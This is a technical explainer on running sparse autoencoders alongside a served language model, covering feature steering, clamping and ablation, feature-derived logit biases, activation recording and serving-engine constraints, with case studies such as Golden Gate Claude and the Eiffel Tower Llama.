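# Using sparse autoencoder features while a language model is being served: steering, logit bias and drift monitoring

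## Sparse features and how a language model is served

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Many features track something recognisable, such as Chinese text, words for cold things, or the word "your". Researchers mostly use SAEs to study how a model works. An operator can also use them while the model is answering people, to change the output by turning a feature up or down (steering), to convert features into a bias on the choice of the next token, or to record which features fire and watch for changes.

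The idea of describing a signal with a few entries from an oversized dictionary is older than language models. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trace it to work by Mallat and Zhang in 1993. At OpenAI, they built an SAE with 16 million features for GPT-4. Using such a dictionary on live traffic requires some knowledge of both the arithmetic of features and the software that runs one model for many users at once, which different people usually look after.

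### One token's path through the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's hidden size. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, has a hidden size of 2,048, and Qwen3.5-27B has one of 5,120. The token's vector is the starting value of its residual stream.

The stream then passes through the layers in order. A layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, which works on each token's vector alone. Both parts take the stream as input and add their output back to it. Because layers only add to the stream, the embedding has a direct path to the end of the model, and an SAE can attach to the stream at any layer.

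Each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) illustrates this with two sentences that open with "The bar", one about a pub's closing time and the other about a piece of metal. The model's vectors at "bar" are the same in both, because the words that distinguish the meanings come later. Because attention works this way, a new token never changes the vectors of earlier tokens, and serving software relies heavily on not having to recompute them.

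After the last layer, the model normalises the vector at the final position and multiplies it by the output matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This produces the logits, one score for each possible next token. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the software either picks the most probable token or samples one according to those probabilities. It then appends the token to the text and repeats the process.

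### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Call the activation vector at the chosen layer x. The SAE does two things with it:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder matrix W_enc has one row per feature, called the feature's encoder direction. Multiplying that row by x and adding the bias gives the feature's pre-activation, which is large when x points along that direction. The activation function σ then sets most of the pre-activations to zero, giving z, the list of feature activations. The decoder matrix W_dec has one column per feature, called the decoder direction, and the reconstruction x̂ adds up these columns, each multiplied by its feature's activation. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes the encoder direction as reading from the residual stream and the decoder direction as writing into it.

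Published SAEs differ in how they prepare the input vector x before encoding it. The SAEs in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) subtract b_dec from x. Gao and colleagues also centre the vector and scale it to length one. Serving code that skips such a step still runs but returns wrong feature activations.

The reconstruction error, e = x − x̂, is the part of x that the SAE fails to reproduce. Training pushes down the squared length of e while limiting the number of active features. These aims conflict because, with a dictionary of fixed size, fewer active features normally means a worse reconstruction (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *Jumping Ahead*), so some error always remains.

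How serious the reconstruction error, e, looks depends on the measure. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions of their 16-million-feature SAE, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. The same SAE scores 98.2% on an older measure, whose baseline is deleting the activations altogether. The 10% figure is more useful to an operator, because nobody would serve a model with its activations deleted. The loss it shows is also why careful steering code does not pass only the reconstruction to the next layer. Jørgensen and Hansen compute e first, change the feature they care about, and add e back, so that everything the SAE missed is left unchanged. Monitoring has no such remedy, because someone who looks only at features cannot see what is in e.

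### Thresholds and TopK

The activation function σ affects how much computation a server needs to use an SAE. Early SAEs used ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so many features activate weakly on tokens where they don't apply. JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues brought to SAEs, gives each feature its own threshold θ. It sets pre-activations below θ to zero and leaves those above θ unchanged. TopK ranks the pre-activations of all features at a token and keeps only the k largest.

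A toy SAE shows the difference. It takes three-dimensional activation vectors as input and has four features with invented labels. Both biases are zero, and each feature uses the same direction for encoding and decoding. The threshold is 0.5 for every feature, and the TopK version keeps the two most active features. Token A has the activation vector (2.0, 0.9, 0.3) and token B has (2.0, 0.9, 1.2).

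| Feature | Direction | Pre-activation (A, B) | After threshold (A, B) | After TopK (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0, 0) | 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0, 2.0 |
| Food | (0, 1, 0) | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9, 0 |
| Past tense | (0, 0, 1) | 0.3, 1.2 | 0, 1.2 | 0, 1.2 |
| Code | (−0.6, −0.8, 0) | −1.92, −1.92 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

On token A, both versions reconstruct (2.0, 0.9, 0) and leave an error of (0, 0, 0.3). On token B, the threshold version keeps three features and reconstructs the vector perfectly. The TopK version can keep only two, so it drops food and leaves an error of (0, 0.9, 0). Food's pre-activation is 0.9 on both tokens, but TopK drops it on token B because past tense is stronger there. Someone monitoring the food feature would see it switch off and might conclude that the subject had changed.

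Like real SAEs, the toy also has more features than dimensions. Four directions cannot all be at right angles to each other in three dimensions, which is why French text pushes the code feature below zero.

Real dictionaries are much larger. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the Qwen Team, covers seven models with a separate SAE for every layer. Each SAE has between about 32,000 and 128,000 features, and TopK keeps 50 or 100 of them per token. For Qwen3.5-27B, each SAE is 16 times as wide as the model's hidden size of 5,120, which gives 81,920 features. Encoding one token at one layer therefore takes 5,120 × 81,920, or about 419 million, multiplications. The model itself needs roughly 27 billion per token, so one SAE adds under 2%. Running the SAEs for all 64 layers would about double the arithmetic.

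With a threshold, an operator who wants to watch 20 features can compute only those 20 pre-activations, which takes around 100,000 multiplications. TopK requires computing the pre-activations for the whole dictionary, because whether a feature is kept depends on all the others.

Many SAEs are trained with one activation function and then run with another to get the benefits of both. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) trained a TopK SAE with 512,000 features on GPT-4o, with k at 64. For monitoring, they replaced TopK with one threshold shared by all features, set so that 64 features fired per token on average. They note that this lets them compute each feature independently. However, Gao and colleagues found that a threshold matched TopK only while it kept fewer features active than in training, and that its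 reconstructions were worse when it kept more active.

BatchTopK, described in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), ranks pre-activations across a whole batch of tokens, so a token with little content uses few features and one with more content uses many. On a live server, one user's text could then change which features are active in another's, so the ranking practically has to be replaced for serving. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this in the usual way, training with BatchTopK and then running with a fixed threshold estimated from training statistics.

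### How features get their labels

Training produces features with numbers but no names. *DECODE* (2026) puts the typical dictionary at 16,384 to 262,144 features, far too many for people to inspect, so researchers have a language model write a short description of each feature from the passages on which it fires most strongly. An operator who already has a behaviour in mind can instead run one set of texts that shows the behaviour and one that does not, then pick the features whose average activation differs most. Jørgensen and Hansen use existing human labels, matching features to the tags on Stack Exchange posts.

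A label based on a feature's top passages is often too broad. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that fires on "Tom", but only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the data follows "Hello", the description will probably just be "Tom", and it will score perfectly when tested on the same data. An informal check on a subset of features used regular expressions in place of the descriptions. About half were near perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

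Labels also often fail to distinguish features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) re-examined 722 features that people had annotated in two small models and found that 82.1% shared their label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 of them. Some of this overlap surely reflects terse annotation, and features from different layers may well track the same thing. Still, an operator who searches a feature list for "plural nouns" can't tell from the label which match to use.

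Descriptions drawn from passages are also limited for steering because, as Liu and Deng point out, they cover when a feature fires but not what changes in the model when someone turns the feature up. The token projection provides a partial check. It multiplies the feature's decoder direction by the output matrix to indicate which tokens the feature makes more likely.

### How an engine serves many users

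An inference engine is the software that runs a model for the public. vLLM and SGLang are two widely used open-source engines. *Inside vLLM* (Gordic) describes the engine's work as a loop with three stages. The engine chooses which requests to advance, runs the model once and samples tokens, then appends those tokens to their requests and checks which requests are finished.

Each request goes through two phases. In prefill, the engine processes the whole prompt at once and produces the first new token. In decode, it generates the rest, one token per step. Attention needs two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token at every layer. Since earlier tokens never change, the engine computes these vectors once and keeps them in the key-value cache. Engines can also share cached blocks between requests that begin with the same text, which Gordic calls prefix caching. The model does not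 run again on the shared text, so a recorder attached to the forward pass captures no activations for those tokens.

Prefill usually keeps the GPU's arithmetic units busy, while decode spends most of its time reading all the model's weights from memory to compute a single token per request. An SAE adds its own weights. At 16 bits per number, the encoder from the Qwen example takes up about 0.84 gigabytes, which the GPU has to read at every decode step if it runs the full dictionary.

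The model's weights have to be read from memory at each step however many requests are being processed, so it is more efficient to process many together. Continuous batching updates the batch at every step, adding new requests and removing finished ones without waiting for the slowest. vLLM joins the tokens of all requests in the batch into one sequence, and its attention code restricts each request to its own tokens. A single forward pass may therefore include part of one person's prompt and the latest token from each of thirty other conversations.

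Batching trades off throughput, the tokens per second across all users, against latency, the time one user waits. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a decode step of 19.4 milliseconds for 32 requests, or about 1,650 tokens per second for the server and 52 for each user. Latency is commonly measured as the time to the first token, which depends on prefill, and the time per token after that. Any extra work inside the forward pass lengthens the step for everyone in the batch, including users who didn't request that work.

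Batching can also slightly change the activations for a given prompt, because the batch size affects the order in which the GPU adds numbers, and the GPU rounds at each addition. Zhao and colleagues show how such differences can grow into different answers. A feature close to its threshold may also fire in one batch but not in another, so logs of feature activity contain some noise unrelated to the text.

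Tensor parallelism also complicates access to the model's internals. It splits the matrices of each layer across several GPUs, which compute their shares and exchange partial results. A large SAE can be split too, and TopK has an advantage here because the number of active features per token is known beforehand. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) divides the encoder by feature and the decoder by model dimension, so the GPUs need to exchange only the k active features of each token. In training on 128 GPUs, the fastest version ran 2.9 times as fast as a baseline that split both parts by feature. The same reduction in communication should apply to serving.

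CUDA graphs are the other complication. A forward pass is a long series of small GPU operations, and the CPU that launches them one by one can become the bottleneck. A CUDA graph records the series once and replays it with a single launch. The replay needs fixed sizes and memory addresses, so an engine with 31 tokens to process might pad the batch to 32 and use the graph recorded for that size. LMSYS's *Advanced CUDA Graph Techniques in SGLang* (2026) explains that ordinary Python does not run inside a replayed graph. Suppose a researcher inserts Python code that adds a feature direction if a certain user has asked for it. The addition may be recorded, but the "if" runs only once, during recording.

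Turning graphs off solves that problem but slows the server. On the open model gpt-oss-120b, LMSYS measured prefill at 1.93 times the ordinary speed with a full graph and 1.70 times with a breakable graph, which stops at marked functions, runs them as normal Python and then resumes. SAE code could run in such a break.

### What steering, logit bias and recording need

Steering requires the most from the serving engine, which must let outside code change the residual stream partway through the forward pass, at the right layer and only on the rows that belong to the right request. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026), a plug-in for vLLM, lets each request override the steering vector, its strength and the layers. vLLM stores the residual stream as two separate tensors, as *VERS* (2026) notes, so a steering hook has to edit their sum. When a model spans several GPUs, the change has to happen inside the split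 computation; *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering there keeps the key-value cache usable and needs no second pass. However, the cache carries the effect of steering forward, because steering alters the keys and values of later layers. A request without steering must not reuse these through prefix caching. vLLM's "cache salt" setting could prevent such reuse by restricting cached blocks to requests with the same salt.

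A logit bias is much easier to support. It is a list of numbers, one per vocabulary token, that the engine adds to the logits just before sampling, leaving the model's layers unchanged. Engines already modify logits at this point. For example, vLLM sets the logits of forbidden tokens to minus infinity to force an answer into a given format. A fixed bias computed in advance from a feature's token projection adds almost no computation during serving. If the bias has to depend on which features are currently active, the SAE must run during the forward pass.

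Recording only reads activations, so it cannot change the model's answer, but it has to move a lot of data. In *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) identify the link between GPU and main memory as the limit. When activations arrive faster than the link can carry them, they fill GPU memory that the key-value cache needs and eventually delay the model. For Qwen3.5-27B, one token's residual stream takes 10,240 bytes per layer at 16 bits per number, so a 10,000-token prompt produces about 6.6 gigabytes across all 64 layers.

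Running the SAE on the GPU first reduces the amount of data. A hundred active features, each with a four-byte index and a two-byte value, take 600 bytes per layer, about a seventeenth of the raw vector. But the operator then has to choose the SAE before the traffic arrives. If a better SAE comes out later, the operator has no raw activations to run it on, and the reconstruction error is also lost.

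## Golden Gate Claude and the Eiffel Tower Llama: turning up one feature

In May 2024, Anthropic ran the best-known public demonstration of feature steering. For one day, people could chat with a version of Claude 3 Sonnet, then its medium-sized production model, in which the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was turned up. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, a user who asked how to spend $10 was told to drive across the bridge and pay the toll. A request for a love story produced one about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic changed the model's activations while it was answering, without prompting it to play a bridge or training it further.

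The feature came from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which Anthropic published the same week. The researchers trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. One of that SAE's features fired most strongly on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, in languages from Greek to Korean, and also on pictures of it. It fired more weakly on similar bridges and other landmarks. When the researchers held the feature at ten times the highest activation seen in the SAE's training data, Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic's announcement does not give the strength used in the public version.

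According to an appendix to *Scaling Monosemanticity*, interesting results typically required values this far outside the normal range. The team mostly tried multiples of the maximum between −10 and 10. At 100 times the maximum, the model tended to repeat one token forever. The researchers suspected that a concept normally activates several related features together, so a single feature has to be set higher when it is changed alone.

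Another feature fired on errors in computer code, and steering it worked with both positive and negative values. Holding it at three times its maximum made Sonnet invent an error message for correct code. Holding it at minus five times its maximum made Sonnet predict the output that a faulty program would have given without its typo. The researchers had interpreted these features only from the text on which they fire, so the results are good evidence that the features also influence what the model writes. But these are selected examples, and the team did not measure how often steering succeeds. The team also compared features with steering vectors built from one or two example texts, and in five of seven cases only the feature worked. However, the researchers had picked seven cases where feature steering was already known to work, which biases the comparison in favor of features.

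### Adding, clamping and ablating

Write d_i for the decoder direction of feature i and z_i for its activation at the current token. The three ways to steer are then:

Adding: x′ = x + α d_i

Clamping: x′ = x + (c − z_i) d_i

Ablating: x′ = x − z_i d_i

Adding makes the same change at every token. Clamping makes whatever change brings the feature to the chosen value c, and ablating is clamping with c = 0. The clamping formula comes from writing x as the SAE's reconstruction plus the reconstruction error:

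x = b_dec + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … + e

Replacing z_i with c changes only one term of this sum, so the new vector is the old one plus (c − z_i) d_i. A server that uses this formula keeps the error e and never has to compute the reconstruction. Keeping e matters a great deal in Sonnet, because the SAEs left up to 35% of the variance in the activations in e.

The toy SAE from the previous section illustrates the arithmetic for token A and a second token with no food in it. The food feature's direction is (0, 1, 0).

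| Operation on the food feature | Token A (food 0.9) | Second token (food 0) |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2.0, 0.9, 0.3) | (2.0, 0, 0.3) |
| Add 3 | (2.0, 3.9, 0.3) | (2.0, 3.0, 0.3) |
| Clamp to 3 | (2.0, 3.0, 0.3) | (2.0, 3.0, 0.3) |
| Ablate | (2.0, 0, 0.3) | (2.0, 0, 0.3) |

Every operation leaves the reconstruction error, the 0.3 in the last position, unchanged. Adding and clamping differ only where the feature is already active, and ablating has no effect where the feature is inactive.

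The operations also differ in how much compute they need. For adding, *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) multiplies the decoder direction by the feature's maximum activation and a coefficient. It notes that an operator can compute this vector once and store it, so no SAE has to run during serving. Clamping needs z_i at every token, which takes little compute with a threshold SAE but not with a TopK SAE.

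Turning a behaviour down is often harder than turning one up. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a 2024 demonstration, since withdrawn, that let users set each feature anywhere between plus and minus its maximum. Goodfire found that strengthening a behaviour usually took one feature, while suppressing it often took several. The SAE contained "echo" features that fired on similar text, and Goodfire suggests that the model may also restore a single feature after someone removes it.

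The formula changes only one term of the sum, but the other features' activations can still change when the vector is encoded again. Suppose an operator clamps the toy's code feature, with direction (−0.6, −0.8, 0), to 2 on token A. The vector becomes (0.8, −0.7, 0.3). Encoding it again gives 0.8 for French, down from 2.0, and zero for food. Code's own pre-activation rises from −1.92 to only 0.08, which is still below the threshold. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) gives the general rule that a push of α along one feature shifts another by about α times the cosine similarity of their directions. Here the similarity of code and French is −0.6, so French falls by 1.2. The paper also finds that a feature with many close neighbours can change refusal behaviour at a much smaller strength than an isolated one.

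### How hard to push

An operator can infer little from a coefficient of 10 alone. If d_i has length one, α is the length of the change, and its effect depends on its size relative to the length, or norm, of x. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) measured average norms of about 1,577 in a Qwen model, 772 in a Gemma model and 35 in a Llama model. A change of length 10 is therefore less than 1% of the norm in the Qwen model and 29% in the Llama model. The norm also varies within a conversation. In the Qwen model it averaged only about 840 on the answer tokens, so a change of length 1,000 was 63% of the norm on the prompt and 119% on the answer.

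*Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) found that activation norms grow from layer to layer, so later layers need larger coefficients. Anthropic stated strength as a multiple of the feature's maximum, which adjusts for the feature's usual range but not for the layer's activation norm.

Normalisation explains much of why a strong push ruins the text. Each layer rescales its input to a standard length, which leaves mainly the direction. A push at right angles to x, with half its norm, turns the vector by 27 degrees, and after rescaling the original content keeps 89% of its size. If the push has three times the norm of x, the vector turns by 72 degrees and the original content shrinks to 32%. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) tested seven models and found that concepts are encoded mainly in the direction. The norm still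 affected stability. Under strong steering, letting it grow a little reduced perplexity (a measure of how unlikely a text is under a model) by a factor of up to 1.8.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that as α grows without limit, the logits depend only on the steering vector and no longer on the prompt. Its vectors are differences between average activations on two sets of texts, not SAE features, but this limit holds for any added direction.

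Their simplified model also explains the useful range below that limit. As α rises, the probability of most tokens rises, peaks and then falls, and tokens unrelated to the concept peak earlier than related ones. At moderate strengths, words about the concept are therefore favoured and several of them remain likely. At higher strengths, a few tokens take nearly all the probability. Experiments on eleven language models showed the same rise and fall. The peaks shift with the prompt, so a strength that suits one question may be wrong for the next. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the largest strength before the output clearly breaks down, then searching below it for the strength that brings out the concept most with an acceptable loss of quality.

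Each feature also needs its own steering strength. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered Llama 3.3 70B with SAE features and found that a uniform strength produced gibberish with some features and was too weak for others. Ramp Labs' *How we built Steer, our interpretability playground* reports the same problem for dense vectors averaged from about 70 pairs of contrasting sentences.

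### Repeating the demonstration on an open model

Anthropic did not release Sonnet's weights or its SAEs, so outsiders could not check the demonstration directly. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) at Hugging Face tried to reproduce it with a different landmark and a much smaller open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

Louapre searched for the feature on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features and steering with them. Published SAEs covered seven of the model's 32 layers, and all seven had Eiffel Tower features. Louapre chose layer 15 because middle layers tend to hold more abstract concepts. That layer had one clear candidate, feature 21576, whose strongest activations were all on mentions of the tower.

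Nobody would have found this feature from its token projection. The tokens with the highest scores include "lump", "stalk" and "Vintage", and even their scores are tiny. Yet turning the feature up makes the model talk about the Eiffel Tower, so the effect must come through the later layers. A logit bias computed from the same projection would probably have missed the concept.

Finding the right steering strength took more work. The feature's highest activation in the data was 4.77, so Anthropic's range of five to ten times the maximum corresponded to values from about 25 to 50. On Neuronpedia, anything above 20 almost always produced gibberish. At 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by claiming to be a large metal structure, but when asked for business ideas, it didn't obviously mention the tower. At 11, it included the tower in its business ideas but answered "Who are you?" with gibberish.

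Louapre then measured the activations and found that their norm roughly equals the layer number, so it is about 15 at layer 15. We can use this norm to compare steering strengths stated in different ways. The angles again assume that the steering vector is perpendicular to the activation.

| Coefficient | Multiple of the feature's maximum | Share of the norm | Turn in direction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
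| 5 | 1.0 | 33% | 18° | Little visible effect up to here |
| 8.5 | 1.8 | 57% | 30° | Best overall score |
| 11 | 2.3 | 73% | 36° | Works on one prompt, gibberish on another |
| 47.7 | 10 | 318% | 73° | Gibberish |

Louapre could not explain why Sonnet tolerated having the bridge feature set to ten times its maximum activation. That maximum may have been a smaller fraction of the norm of Sonnet's activations, but Anthropic has not published the model's dimensions, so nobody outside the company can calculate the fraction. A larger model may also tolerate stronger steering.

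### What the measurements found

To choose a coefficient systematically, Louapre had the open model GPT-OSS grade each answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is zero if any of them is zero. Louapre also used three measures that require less compute: how improbable the answer was under the unsteered model, how many three-word sequences it repeated, and whether it contained "eiffel".

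In a sweep of the steering coefficient, the output changed little below 5. Between 5 and 10, the model began to mention the Eiffel Tower, but its fluency and instruction following dropped abruptly. At higher values, it stopped mentioning the tower and printed strings such as "E E E E". The best value was 8.5, although the curve was noisy even with 50 prompts per point.

On 400 other prompts, steering at 8.5 scored 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for instructions and 0.78 for fluency. Louapre compared this with an unsteered model whose system prompt told it to mention the Eiffel Tower in every response. The prompted model scored 1.55 for fluency and 1.67 overall, while steering scored 0.44 overall. The harmonic mean of steering's three averages is about 1.0. Its overall score is much lower because Louapre calculated the harmonic mean for each answer, and many answers failed completely on at least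 one grade, which matters more to an operator than the averages.

Clamping the feature to 8.5 instead of adding 8.5 made the model mention the Eiffel Tower more often without harming the other scores. Louapre suggests that clamping may counteract other features that suppress the concept, but did not test this. The suggestion is puzzling because z_i is never negative, so clamping to 8.5 never raises the feature more than adding 8.5 does, and raises it less wherever the text already activates it. AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, had found that adding worked better on Gemma models, so the choice may depend on the model or the concept.

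Lowering the temperature to 0.5, which makes sampling less random, and penalising tokens that had already appeared also helped, reducing repetition and improving fluency. Common serving engines already support both settings.

Using more features helped much less. Louapre found 19 Eiffel Tower features across the seven layers and kept the eight in layers 11 to 23. Trying every combination of eight strengths was impractical, so Louapre used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far to choose the next settings to try. Answers steered with two or eight features were slightly more fluent but mentioned the tower slightly less, for a marginal gain overall. The features may be redundant, since those in layers 15 and 19 fire on several of the same texts. The optimisation may also have missed a better combination because the score was noisy.

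None of these changes did as well as the system prompt. The test suits prompting, because the goal fits in one sentence and the judge rewards explicit mentions. It also covers only one concept in one small model. Louapre also found that the prompted model's mentions of the tower tended to be perfunctory.

Steered models also sometimes correct themselves. Louapre describes Llama responses that include a claim to be the Eiffel Tower and then a retraction. McKenzie and colleagues measured self-correction in Llama 3.3 70B by steering it towards subjects unrelated to the question. In one case, the question was how to calculate probability, and the feature turned up was for body positions. The response began with standing and sitting, then included an admission of the mistake and a more relevant answer, all with the steering still on. Corrections succeeded in 3.8% of responses, and in fewer than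 1% for four smaller models. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart.

The off-topic text itself is part of the cause, since an unsteered model given an off-topic opening to continue corrected itself more often than the steered one did. The researchers chose steering strengths that badly damaged the first attempt, so the 3.8% does not measure how often a model would correct itself under milder steering towards something relevant. An operator who tests steering only on short answers could still miss the effect, because the model corrects itself partway through its answer.

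## Steerling-8B: features that act directly on the logits

Louapre's Eiffel Tower feature worked even though its token projection was unrelated to the tower, because the later layers turned the change into words. A direction added after the last layer passes only through the final normalisation and the output matrix, so steering there is nearly the same as adding a fixed list of numbers to the logits. The company Guide Labs built its language model Steerling-8B around such a direct path. Each logit is a sum of contributions from labelled concepts, unlabelled concepts and a remainder.

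### From a steering direction to a logit bias

If x is the residual stream after the last layer and w_v is the output matrix's column for token v, then without normalisation the logit of v would be w_v · x. Adding a·d to x, where d is a feature's decoder direction, would raise that logit by a (w_v · d) on any text. The token projection is the list of w_v · d for all tokens, so steering would equal a logit bias of a times the projection.

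Most current models do normalise, usually by dividing x by its root mean square r and multiplying each dimension by a learned gain. The gain never changes during serving, so an operator can include it in the projection once. Write p_v for the result. The division is harder to deal with, because steering changes the length of the vector and therefore changes r to a new value r′. The steered logits are:

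ℓ′_v = (r / r′) ℓ_v + (a / r′) p_v

The second term is the bias. Its size depends on r′, which varies by position, so the same a gives a slightly different bias at each step. The first term shrinks the original logits whenever steering lengthens the vector, much as a higher sampling temperature would. As a grows, this term goes to zero and only the feature's projection remains, the limit that Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved.

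Suppose three tokens have projections of 0.5, 0.1 and −0.2, with a = 4 and r = 1. If we ignore the change in r, the biases are 2.0, 0.4 and −0.8. Biases multiply the odds of one token over another by e raised to the difference between their biases, so the odds of token 1 over token 2 rise by a factor of e^1.6, or about 5. The last column of the table assumes that steering lengthens the vector by a quarter.

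| Token | Projection | Bias | Original logit | Original probability | With fixed bias | Steered, with normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1 | 9% | 38% | 38% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 | 67% | 56% | 53% |
| 3 | −0.2 | −0.8 | 2 | 24% | 6% | 9% |

Token 2 stays ahead because it was already much more likely in this context. The fixed bias multiplies the odds of token 1 over token 2 by 5 in any context. With normalisation, the factor is 5.4 here because the division also narrows token 2's original lead. It would be 3.6 if the two tokens had started out equally likely.

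Liu and Deng normalise the decoder direction by itself when they compute token projections. For this kind of normalisation, doing so preserves the order of the tokens but not the size of the effect in a real forward pass. An operator can therefore use the projection to see which tokens a feature promotes, but the strength needs to be tuned separately.

### Constant and gated biases

Adding a·d at every step corresponds to a constant logit bias, but the bias from ablating or clamping a feature depends on the feature's current activation z. Ignoring normalisation, ablating a feature after the last layer subtracts z times its projection from the logits, so the bias is large where the feature is strongly active and zero where it is off. An operator can also strengthen a feature in proportion to its activation by adding a gated bias of s·z·p_v, where s sets the strength.

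With the projections above and s = 1, an activation of 4 gives the same bias as in the table and an activation of 0 gives none. A gated bias suits a subject that has already come up, but it can't introduce a new one because it has no effect until the feature fires. A constant bias can introduce a new subject, but it favours the same tokens whether the model is writing a recipe or a computer program.

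A gated bias also needs the feature's activation at every step, and the engine has to match each activation to the right request in the batch.

### Why earlier layers are different

Liu and Deng measured how many features have a projection that makes sense on its own. To pass, a feature's ten highest-scoring tokens had to be similar both in spelling and in the model's own embeddings, and its scores had to be concentrated on a few tokens. In two Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of features passed, with more in the first and last layers than in the middle. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost none passed in the early layers, but over half passed at the final layer. The cutoffs are medians from one reference layer, so the overall percentages depend partly on that choice, but the pattern across Llama's layers barely changed when Liu and Deng varied the cutoffs.

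Llama's early features are easier to interpret when compared with the input embeddings, which show the tokens a feature detects. By layer 11, fewer than 1% of features passed either test. The Eiffel Tower feature sits only a few layers later, so its odd list of tokens is unsurprising.

A coherent projection does predict an effect. Liu and Deng zeroed 100 features with coherent projections in each layer, each on the text where it fires most strongly, and measured the change in the logit of the feature's top token. The median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 across layers, against at most 0.13 for features of similar size without a coherent projection. In the larger Gemma model, the effect was greatest near the final layer. These conditions favour large effects, and smaller activations would have smaller effects.

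Other features mainly influence attention. Some write into the vectors that determine which earlier tokens the next layer attends to. Zeroing one of these features changed its target attention pattern a median of at least 43 times as much as zeroing a matched feature did. A logit bias cannot reproduce this effect because it is applied after the last attention step.

Steering an earlier layer also alters the key-value cache, so it can affect later tokens even after the operator turns it off. A logit bias affects later steps only by changing which tokens the engine selects, so requests with and without it can safely share cached prefixes.

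### Using the bias in a serving engine

An operator can compute the projection once and store it. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, a full vector at four bytes per number takes 0.4 megabytes. Keeping only the 100 largest entries, with their token IDs, takes under a kilobyte. The operator should subtract the average of the vector's entries from each entry before truncating. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, but adding it only to the selected tokens would give them an advantage that the full projection would not.

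The engine can then apply the list through a per-request logits processor, a function that edits one request's logits, so two users in the same batch can have different biases.

The main weakness is that the bias acts on tokens, while an operator usually cares about a concept. One of Liu and Deng's features favours "freezer", "chilled" and "frozen". Suppressing only its ten highest-scoring tokens would still let the model write "sub-zero", and raising the logit of "ice" would also make "ice cream" more likely in a text about holidays.

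Words that span several tokens cause another problem, because a constant bias doesn't adjust to which token should come next. Raising the first token can make the model start the word repeatedly, and raising a later one can make the model repeat that token. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) shows a related failure, in which a model pushed too hard towards "yoga" wrote "Yog" followed by a long run of "aog". Some concepts, such as politeness, have no typical token.

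### Steering by token or by feature

Bhalla and colleagues compared token-based edits with SAE features. Their token method used the logit lens, which multiplies an intermediate layer's activations by the output matrix to get a score for each token. They raised one token's score above all others, then converted the scores back into activations with an approximate inverse of the matrix. This differs from a logit bias because the later layers still process the result. They also tried the tuned lens, which adds a learned transformation.

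The test covered four models of up to 8 billion parameters, ten topics such as coffee, chess and San Francisco, and 210 open-ended prompts. An edit succeeded if the topic word appeared in a 30-token continuation. Edits succeeded about 50% of the time with the logit lens and about 60% with the tuned lens, while the text stayed nearly as coherent as without an edit. SAE features needed larger changes and did worse. Prompting the model to talk about the topic gave a better balance of success and coherence than any edit.

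The comparison favours the lenses in two ways. The measure is based on whether a particular word appears, and a lens edit directly makes that word more likely. The SAE edits also passed the reconstruction to the next layer without adding back the reconstruction error, which damaged the activations even before steering. Bhalla and colleagues also blame inaccurate labels. For example, a feature labelled as references to coffee sometimes turned out to be about beans.

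The SAE and lens edits for the same topic pointed in nearly unrelated directions, even when both worked. An SAE feature for coffee can therefore make a model mention coffee without mainly writing the token "coffee" into the residual stream. The lenses lost much of their advantage on harder concepts. For religion and gender, the researchers had to select ten tokens by hand, and for French they could not use the logit lens. No editing method worked consistently across these concepts and models.

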